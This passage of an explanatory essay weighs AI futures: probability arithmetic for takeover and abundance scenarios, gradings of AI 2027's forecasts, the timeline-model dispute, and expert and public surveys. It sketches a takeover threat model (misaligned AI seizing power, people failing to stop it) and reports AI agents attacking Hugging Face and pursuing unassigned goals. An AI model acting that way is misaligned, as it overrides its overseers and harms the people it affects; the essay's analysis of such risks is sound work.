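| China plans to steal OpenBrain's best model | No, though rivalry could make companies less careful |
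| The AI systems are misaligned | Yes, if the AI seizes power for its own ends |
| Researchers discover the deception, but the company continues | No, they might never discover it |
| People fail to stop the AI | Yes |
| It kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | No, it could leave people alive |

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that AI becomes capable enough to take over by 2040, a 40% chance that such an AI is dangerously misaligned, and a 40% chance that people then fail to stop it. With these invented figures, the chance of a takeover is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 10%. If the reader gives the other four details chances of 20%, 50%, 30% and 30%, the chance of the whole story is below 0.1%, so a takeover is about 100 times as likely as the story. A critic who calls *AI 2027* very improbable is right about the sequence of events, but that improbability is weak evidence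 about the general danger. A detailed account of the past ten years would have looked just as improbable ten years ago.

The abundance story has fewer steps, but all of them have to succeed. Somebody has to invent machines that can do most work cheaply, companies have to deploy them widely, which takes factories, power stations and permission, and the gains have to reach everyone. Suppose invention has a 70% chance, deployment after that has a 60% chance, and the story relies on a universal basic income to share the gains, which has a 20% chance if the other steps succeed. The whole story then has a chance of about 8%. Much of the vivid detail in abundance stories is about cures, robots and cheap energy, so they can seem very likely to a reader who has hardly thought about distribution.

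But a country could also share the gains through a public fund, shorter working hours on full pay or more free services. If a basic income and these three policies each had an independent 20% chance, the chance of at least one would be 59%, and the chance of abundance would rise to about 25%. They are probably not independent, because all four need a government willing to redistribute. If there is a 40% chance of such a government, and each policy has an independent 50% chance under it and no chance otherwise, the chance of at least one falls to about 38% and the chance of abundance to 16%.

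Adding a deadline lowers any of these figures. Musk's version, in which money becomes meaningless within ten years, has to be less likely than one in which this happens at any time this century.

### What a reader can calculate

Readers can check some things without knowing anything about AI. A story can't be more probable than any of its steps, and the probabilities of futures that exclude one another can't add up to more than 100%. Readers can also work out how much unknown common causes could change an estimate. If someone has estimated eight steps separately at 80% each, the whole story could have any probability from 0% to 80%, depending on how the steps are related. If ten routes have a 5% probability each, the chance that at least one occurs could be anywhere from 5%, if they always occur together, to 50%, if no two can occur together.

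Changing one figure at a time also helps show which disagreements are worth having. In the takeover example, raising the chance that people fail to stop the AI, from 40% to 80%, doubles the result, while changing China's plans has no direct effect on it.

The probabilities, the choice of steps, the list of routes and the strength of the links between them all remain matters of judgement. Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* suggests asking where each detail in a forecast came from. The events at Hugging Face are evidence that AI systems can pursue goals nobody gave them. But there are only arguments for the claim that people would fail to stop a far more capable system, and two readers who agree on all the arithmetic could reasonably put the chance at 10% and 80%.

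## How have dated scenarios held up against events?

Some AI scenarios included dates that have now passed, so readers who disagree about those scenarios can settle part of the argument by comparing them with what happened.

To score a scenario, a reader lists every dated claim and separates quantities, such as a company's revenue, from events, such as a government merging its AI companies. An event can only be marked as having happened by its date or not, while a quantity also shows how fast progress was compared with the scenario. If a writer expected a test score to rise by 20 points in a year and it rose by 10, progress was half as fast as expected. Claims that were already true at publication deserve no credit, and vague claims are hard to prove wrong.

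### The 2021 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The essay describes each year from 2022 to 2026 as realistically as he could. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded the 35 claims about the first three years and found the results impressive.

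| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The proportion of correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, which is unsurprising because each error takes a story further from events. Some events came sooner than predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of Kokotajlo's later co-authors, notes that Kokotajlo expected America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't come. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, still calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

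The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts. With half credit for partial hits, it scores 57%. Kokotajlo scores 67% by the same rule, though he was forecasting up to three years ahead. The comparison is rough because nobody has checked whether the two sets of claims were equally difficult.

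There is also a selection problem, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers look back at this essay because it did well. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's judgement because it became famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

### How fast is the world moving compared with *AI 2027*?

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland scored the scenario's claims about 2025. They estimated that the quantities it forecast were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and thought most of its other predictions were on schedule.

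| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

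The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which mostly kept pace. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The assessment instead uses averages by category, which give a lower 58–66%. This is a good choice because it keeps computing power from dominating the result.

The weakest result was for uplift, the amount by which AI tools speed up AI research. One of the authors, replying to a post on Second Thoughts, attributed its score of 17% mostly to a revised starting estimate. After *AI 2027* appeared, a controlled trial by the testing organisation METR found that early-2025 AI tools had made experienced programmers slower, so the authors lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 is now about the same as their original estimate for the start of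 that year.

Estimates of uplift still vary widely. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR considers this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of four times, and Kokotajlo uses two. The whole acceleration in *AI 2027* depends on uplift, so uncertainty about it matters much more than uncertainty about revenue.

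AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in August 2026 and put the pace at 70–90%, with Kokotajlo settling on about 75%. Not all of the increase reflects faster AI progress, because the group also changed its measures. It dropped the mid-2025 test scores, including the SWE-bench miss, along with older predictions about computing power. Its largest error was about how important the public considers AI, which had not risen in the survey it had chosen. The group now wonders whether it should have picked a different measure. Perhaps it should have, but replacing measures because the predictions missed would make the scorecard too generous.

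The scenario's predictions of events for mid-2026 were also less accurate than its numerical predictions. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI companies, but as far as the authors can tell, this has not happened. The leading American company in the story can protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but the authors doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic can protect themselves even against their own AI agents. Chinese models, however, are about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the story.

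In all these gradings, the authors judged their own work, chose the measures and supplied their own estimates where nobody had good data. Their reputations depend partly on the results. They publish their calculations and list their misses, which makes the gradings useful, but an independent grading using measures chosen in advance would be stronger evidence.

### What time horizons and the Epoch index can show

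METR's time horizon has become the most widely used measure of what AI agents can do. It measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, for an AI system to complete it at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. By early 2026, the 80% horizon for coding was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the *AI 2027* authors' model that matches the scenario's speed. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), another forecaster found that his January prediction for the 50% horizon already looked too low by early March.

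The same model run reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. To check that, METR would need many tasks that take people weeks, and these are slow and expensive to build. It is also unclear how long the horizon has to be before AI can replace programmers. Two of the scenario's forecasters used the same data, but one put the threshold at 1.5 months and the other at 10 years.

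The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. In August 2026, AI Futures Project put the best models at 161, rising by about 15 points a year. The index is good for comparing models, and the estimate of a seven-month gap between America and China comes from it. But its points have no everyday meaning, so we can't use it to tell at what score a clerk would lose her job to AI.

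People can also agree about future test scores and disagree about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone who expects scores to rise quickly may still expect AGI late because they think the tests are a poor guide to it. Forecasters as a group slightly overestimated AI's SWE-bench score for the end of 2025 (88%, against an actual 81%) and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

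### The dispute over the timeline model

The most detailed criticism of *AI 2027* concerned the calculation behind its dates. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code used to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of the best human programmers much faster and more cheaply.

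In one version of the model, the 80% time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the total time for all future doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The forecasters gave this accelerating curve a weight of roughly 40–45%.

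titotal found other faults. The authors had fitted a curve to an AI research test, but the code didn't use it; the forecasters typed in their own dates instead. Run backwards, the model implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made it only 3–30% faster. titotal also drew six curves that could each arguably fit METR's 11 data points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

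AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points but rejects the overall verdict. The backwards result came from a bug, and fixing it delayed the median date by nine months. All the corrections together, including another critic's and a few of the authors' own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler of the two models. This nearly doubled the forecast time from April 2025, from 28 months to 55. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid each critic $500.

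They still stand by the accelerating curve and would now give it more weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. If AI can reach that level with a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is a reasonable argument that growth will eventually accelerate, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

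Part of the dispute concerned a widely shared graph of the time horizons in *AI 2027*. The graph did not come from the model, and a coding error made it rise too steeply in 2025. Real progress ran at 0.66 of the pace shown in the graph but 1.04 of the pace the model predicted, so it could appear either behind schedule or slightly ahead.

A third writer, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomes the substance of the criticism but thinks titotal in places demands too close a match with past data. That is fair if the question is whether 2027 was possible. But the model also seemed to offer a way to calculate the date, and on that titotal has the better case, because correcting some errors moved the date by more than two years. Even FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters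 did.

### The authors' revised dates

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AGI more strictly than this account does, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By that definition, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's from 2031 to the beginning of 2035. Several newspapers presented this as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), AI Futures Project replies that it was never confident of 2027, and that the newspapers compared its old most likely year with its new medians. It is right about the comparison, but the medians did move back by about two and a half to three and a half years in nine months.

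By August 2026 their estimates had become slightly shorter again. One method stretches the scenario's calendar. In the story, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months, until mid-2027, and at 60% it would take 35 months, until early 2028. This assumes a constant pace, although the authors expect computing power to grow more slowly and AI to speed up its own research.

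They have also narrowed their forecasts, so the dates now apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or the companies slow it down, a late arrival will no longer count as a miss, and nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

### Normal technology and abundance

The calmer scenarios have mostly avoided dates. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, mainly claims that organisations usually take decades to change how they work, so testing the claim will also take decades. Some early evidence fits this view, such as the limited adoption of AI agents in 2025, but *AI 2027* also predicted that, so this evidence doesn't favour either scenario. OpenAI's rapid revenue growth is mild evidence against slow adoption, though spending by a few heavy users could explain much of it.

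*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptical forecast, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. Even with a date, this will be hard to score. Some people would say that the attack on Hugging Face already makes the first prediction wrong, and others would say that it was a security failure like many before it.

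Abundance promises have a different problem, because many of their timelines start from an event that hasn't happened. Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years, but only once "powerful AI" arrives, so slow medical progress before then can't prove him wrong. The arrival date can be checked, since Anthropic has predicted early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives that about a 6% chance and calls it unfortunate that the company made no intermediate predictions to check.

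Altman's prediction that 2026 would bring systems with novel insights looks roughly right. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster revisits his prediction that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal this year. He thought he had lost when AI began proving obscure theorems by the dozen, but on closer inspection he found the result more ambiguous. Musk's predictions have held up less well. *2025 in AI predictions* rates his claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 "mostly false", though it notes that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. He has since predicted AGI by the end of 2026, according to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*.

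These near-term claims are all about what AI can do, not who will benefit. The abundance forecast closest to a full test is still Keynes's from 1930, which was about right on living standards but badly wrong in predicting a fifteen-hour work week.

### Why a good start says little about the ending

*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which people die and one in which they become rich. Both endings share the same events until the story splits, so even if every prediction before the split came true, that would not show which ending is more likely.

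Suppose the first half of a story has a 20% chance of coming true, and the second half has a 10% chance if the first half happens. The whole story then has a 2% chance. If the first half comes true, the chance of the whole story rises to 10%, but the estimate for the second half is still the same 10%. Early success could justify somewhat more trust in the writers' judgement, but people who are good at predicting test scores may not be good at predicting what a president would do during a crisis.

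A forecast can get most of its measurable parts right and still fail because of one other part. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of Ajeya Cotra's older forecast. According to the review, she came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become, but her whole estimate was off because she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year instead of 200%. In *AI 2027*, the similar weak point could be the goals that training gives to AI systems. Another commenter observes that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

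Some of the clearest misses in *AI 2027* so far have been about politics. China's government hasn't taken over its AI industry, and the survey chosen to measure public attention to AI shows no growth. These few misses aren't enough to show that the scenario is less accurate about politics than about technology. But its endings depend on political predictions, including whether rival governments race and whether the public pushes back, and a fast-rising time horizon isn't evidence for either.

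## What futures do experts and the public imagine and expect?

Whether the public resists AI depends partly on the futures people can imagine and partly on the ones they expect, and these can be very different. Someone may describe a war with robots in detail but be sure it will never happen. The same person may expect AI to improve hospitals but have trouble saying how. Opinion polls mostly measure expectations, so finding out what people can imagine usually takes a longer conversation.

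### Sixty students imagine the future

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports on interviews with 60 students in Budapest. The first 30 took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were 19 to 23 years old, and about half were women. To hear from people without technical training, the researchers left out STEM students and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

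The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good long-term future involving AI and robots, without considering how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, the students said what they expected to happen.

Students readily described bad futures, such as people fleeing from robots through burning cities, machines ruling as dictators, and humans with nothing useful left to do. During the interviews, 50 of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. About a third used a film as shorthand for a whole future, like the student who answered "Like the Matrix!" One said that *The Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it. Eight students denied that science fiction had influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it unprompted.

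Students described good futures more briefly and vaguely than bad ones. Some mentioned better healthcare and education, or safer countries, but the most common theme by far was comfort, with robots that cook, clean and wash the dishes. Hardly anyone drew on science fiction for the good future, and a few of those who did used the happy scenes at the start of a film, before anything goes wrong. More than half said the bad future was easier to describe, while a smaller group said the good one was.

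Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures, and some students gave the same explanation. One pointed out that a world where everyone is happy offers little drama. This is plausible, but the interviews can't show that films caused the gap. The study had no comparison group of people who grew up without these stories, and people may find disaster easier to describe whatever the subject. Interviews about another subject, such as new medicines, would help show whether the gap is specific to AI.

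The bad futures also changed more of society than the good ones. Civilisation collapsed or machines took over the government, whereas people in the good futures mostly lived as they do now, but with less housework. Qubit's *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni*, a summary of the study for Hungarian readers, adds that students seldom imagined major changes to ownership, power or inequality. In Cave and Dihal's terms, the students mostly hoped for ease and feared an uprising, the same poorly matched pair as in the abundance and "Terminator" stories.

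### Imagining a future without expecting it

Most of the students did not expect the disasters they described. Two thought science fiction was highly realistic, six thought it entirely unrealistic, and the rest typically said that films exaggerate problems that could be real. Students tended to think the very bad futures were unlikely and 100 to 200 years away. They were more likely to expect modest improvements, such as robots that help around the house.

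The experiments on imagination described earlier suggest that picturing an event makes it seem more likely. If that happened to these students, it was not enough to make most of them expect a robot war. A few became more positive about AI because they found the films so one-sided.

The students didn't always distinguish what they could easily imagine from what they expected. One said the good future was easier to imagine because he thought it more likely and wanted it to happen. Vicsek and Pinter suspect that some of these answers reflect wishful thinking, so more students may have found the bad future easier to imagine than said so.

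By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar systems. They relied less on films and talked more about false information, lost jobs and unfair decisions by software. In the first round, students often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, but by the second this belief had mostly disappeared. Using AI did not make the good futures they imagined much more ambitious, though. The two rounds involved different students, and much else happened in the three years between them, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from using AI.

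Sixty students in one city can't represent Hungary or the rest of the world. Young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than others, and they have probably seen more stories about technological disaster than older people. Vicsek and Pinter expect similar patterns elsewhere because Hungarian popular culture depends heavily on Hollywood, and no student mentioned any local science fiction. Their guess is reasonable for much of Europe and North America, but less so for countries with their own well-known robot stories, such as Japan.

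To help close the gap, the researchers recommend backcasting with members of the public. In an earlier backcasting exercise, AI experts arrived at a vision of AI tied to wellbeing, nature and justice, which was far richer than what most of the students described. But the experts could be expected to say more, since they had a workshop to consider the question and the students had only a few minutes. The researchers also warn that "positive" visions may mainly reflect the interests of wealthy people in rich countries.

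### What does the public expect?

Polls reach far more people than interviews do, but collect only short answers. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% said the same about AI becoming so advanced that humans could no longer control it. So at least 10% of the sample thought it likely that people would lose control of AI, but not that AI would destroy humanity.

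These figures don't mean that Americans put the chance of extinction at 53%, since one person may use "somewhat likely" for a 20% chance and another for 70%. The fear didn't come from a general dislike of the technology, since 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The poll took place long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it doesn't measure how the events of 2026 affected public opinion.

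Polls about concern don't measure how likely people think an outcome is. A homeowner can be concerned about fire, and buy insurance against it, while thinking a fire very unlikely. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a 2024 survey by the Existential Risk Observatory in which more than half of Americans were concerned about existential threats from AI.

People often expect AI both to help the economy and to destroy jobs. Verian's *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* draws on two surveys that the polling company conducted for the European Commission in 2024, in which 62% of EU citizens expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy and 66% thought it would destroy more jobs than it created. These percentages add up to 128%, so at least about 28% must believe both. The two beliefs are consistent, since output can keep rising while wages fall in Korinek and Suh's model. Over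 the next 20 years, 55% of Europeans expected AI to have a positive effect on daily life and 35% a negative one.

In a worldwide survey from December 2024 by the polling company Ipsos, 65% of people expected AI to lead to job losses and 43% expected it to create jobs, according to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026).

Americans are much less hopeful than the people who build or study AI. For Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 5,410 adults answered questions in August 2024, and AI experts took a separate survey. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* gives figures for particular areas from Stanford University's annual AI report:

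| Share who expect AI to have a positive effect on | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |

Neither group was very hopeful about elections, news or personal relationships. Europeans look far more optimistic about the economy than Americans do (62% against 21%), but some of that gap may come from differences in how the question or the possible answers were worded.

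### How far apart are the experts?

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group published the latest results in September 2026, but they reflect what researchers thought in December 2024.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues for AI research in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The researchers estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

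| Round | Typical estimate for high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Over eight years, researchers' typical forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans fell from 45 years away to 18, which put the date at 2042. But when researchers were asked in 2024 about the automation of every occupation, their typical answer was 2098, 56 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Researchers may have thought of jobs that people would want to keep for humans, but AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Quoting only 2042 as the experts' date leaves out their much later answer to a similar question.

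In the survey's most widely quoted question, researchers estimate the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2024 the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, raised by a minority who gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more. Because the question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction alone.

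Surveys with similar-sounding results can be about different events. NDTV reports that in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, more than 270 experts put the chance of "catastrophic harm" in the next five years at 10% if there are no further safeguards. The study defined this as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would count if its losses were large enough.

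Who is asked matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question as AI Impacts to an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, however, and the question differed slightly by asking about "unimpeded" advances in AI.

| Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
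|---|---|---|
| American adults, October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | 53% called it somewhat or very likely |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Median of 10% |
| Audience at Harvard | Much the same | Median of 40–60% |
| Experts in the MIT study | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years | 10% |

The first row counts people, while the others give probabilities. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 15% would be above the median in the second row, but might well have told YouGov it was unlikely.

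Experts can be hopeful about AI and still take the danger seriously. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Most of the pessimists likewise gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. An expert might put the chance of a good outcome at 70%, a mixed one at 20% and a disaster at 10%. A newspaper could truthfully describe this expert either as an optimist or as a scientist who fears the end of humanity.

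Researchers are more worried about what people will do with AI than about AI that has the wrong goals. In the 2024 round, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 77% for the manipulation of public opinion and 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the 10% median, because researchers can give a risk a 10% probability and still worry more about something else.

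The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the survey of economists described earlier, regularly asks a panel of experts for forecasts that it can later check. Sarma and colleagues report that the typical member expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That member still expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The public expects even less, giving lower figures than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, experts expect US workers to use generative AI for 18% of their working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%.

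A more recent survey found much earlier dates than AI Impacts did. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the website Cybernews questioned 103 contributors to AI research papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The survey also found that 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much easier to achieve than being better and cheaper at everything. Even if the 103 had been a random sample, each percentage could be wrong by about ten points, and the survey may have attracted people with strong opinions.

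Of this group, 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. But 49% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29% expected it to be bad.

Opinion about the right pace may have shifted too. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 34% of researchers were most optimistic about a future with slower AI progress over the next five years, and another 34% preferred faster progress. Nearly 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping that development. The questions and samples differed too much to show how many people changed their minds.

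### Who finds which future plausible?

Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public claims about AI by three beliefs, which she calls valence, effectiveness and trajectory. Valence is whether AI seems good or bad, effectiveness is how well it works, and trajectory is how quickly it will improve, spread and change society. Because people who think AI works well usually also expect fast progress, she combines the last two to get four common positions:

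| | AI works less well or changes the world slowly | AI works very well and changes the world quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral or good** | Normalcy: AI resembles earlier technologies | Hype: AI brings plenty for everyone |
| **Bad** | Denial: AI is overrated and harmful | Doom: AI causes a catastrophe |

On this view, people drawn to the abundance story and people drawn to the "Terminator" story agree about how powerful AI will become and how soon, and disagree only about whether the result will be good. Someone who thinks AI works badly and will hardly improve has a reason to reject both stories.

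Supporters of the "denial" position say that AI doesn't work and also fear that organisations will adopt it too quickly. Morris sees an apparent conflict between these claims, but they are compatible, because an insurer can replace a clerk with software that does the job worse, which would hurt both the clerk and the customers. Morris also thinks the "normalcy" position underestimates the pace of progress, which its supporters would dispute.

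Morris analysed essays, books and media coverage but did not survey anyone, so her framework can organise beliefs but can't show what leads people to hold them. Existing surveys allow a rough check. Experts expect faster progress than the public in most of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts, and the experts Pew Research Center surveyed were far more hopeful than the public. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes another survey in which technical experts gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its hazards. So expecting rapid progress doesn't by itself make people pessimistic. However, these surveys covered different experts, and none of the comparisons shows whether the individuals who expect the fastest progress are also the most hopeful.

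Experts' expectations also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may know more about the newest systems. But people who already expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join such a company, and colleagues or a financial stake could influence what they believe. Interviews at a single point in time can't separate these explanations. Even so, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

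This difference could also distort the AI Impacts figures. Leading companies have published less in the venues where the group finds its sample, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. The survey dates could therefore be later than those company researchers expect. Sarma and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists about the field's potential.

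People who speak publicly about the danger are an even less representative group. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one put the chance of human extinction at about 50% and another at 10% or more. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed people are very worried, but not of how common that worry is inside the companies.

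Experts' temperament and training may also influence what they expect. Qubit mentions a 2024 European study in which experts' academic field and natural optimism or pessimism were linked to how positively they judged the future. This is a correlation, since researchers can't assign people a discipline or a personality at random. Someone who worries a lot might choose to study the dangers of technology, and years of studying them might also make a cheerful person worry.

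The gap in optimism between experts and the public may have more to do with work than with views about control. The two groups differ by 50 percentage points on whether AI will improve how people do their jobs, and an AI researcher is more likely than a clerk to earn more as AI spreads. Pew Research Center found that both groups want more personal control over AI and worry that regulation will not go far enough, so greater trust in governments is unlikely to be the main reason for the experts' optimism.

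To test that explanation, pollsters would have to compare people with equally secure jobs and see how much of the gap remained. Separate totals for how many people expect job losses and how many expect extinction can't show whether people who expect to lose their own work are also more likely to expect a catastrophe. If a poll found such a link, fear for one's job might be making disaster seem more plausible, or both beliefs might come from thinking that AI will soon be very capable. Surveying the same people every year, including some who lose their jobs between surveys, would help distinguish between these explanations.

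## How are the two framings used in public debate, and do they persuade?

On 28 April 2026, Elon Musk told a jury in Oakland, California, "We don't want to have a 'Terminator' outcome," and named *Star Trek* as the AI future he wanted. Musk was suing OpenAI, which he had helped to found as a non-profit, for betraying its original mission. As Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, he wanted more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had lost a power struggle and now ran a rival AI company for profit.

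Musk mentioned the film repeatedly over three days of testimony, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told him to stop. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* quotes her as saying, "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case." She had good reason, because the dispute was about whether a charity's leaders could turn it into a business, and neither film helps a jury decide that. Neither story has much about who should own AI either, which was close to the issue in dispute.

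Outside a courtroom nobody can rule the comparison out, and people use the two stories for very different purposes.

### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

Many people who warn about AI avoid the comparison. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people think of robots that loathe humanity and find the idea ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. A writer called skluug quotes both in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and argues that they are wrong:

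1. People may build AI that is more powerful than they are.
2. That AI may not share their goals.
3. The film and the real concern both start from these two possibilities.
4. So when someone asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator*, the honest answer is yes.

The complaint about hatred fails because Skynet attacks people to protect itself. skluug also thinks that avoiding the comparison backfires. People find the plot silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity, so a speaker who rejects the film and then describes the same thing will sound evasive. The film does wrongly give people a fair fight, but correcting this makes the real danger "worse than Terminator" rather than a different kind of danger.

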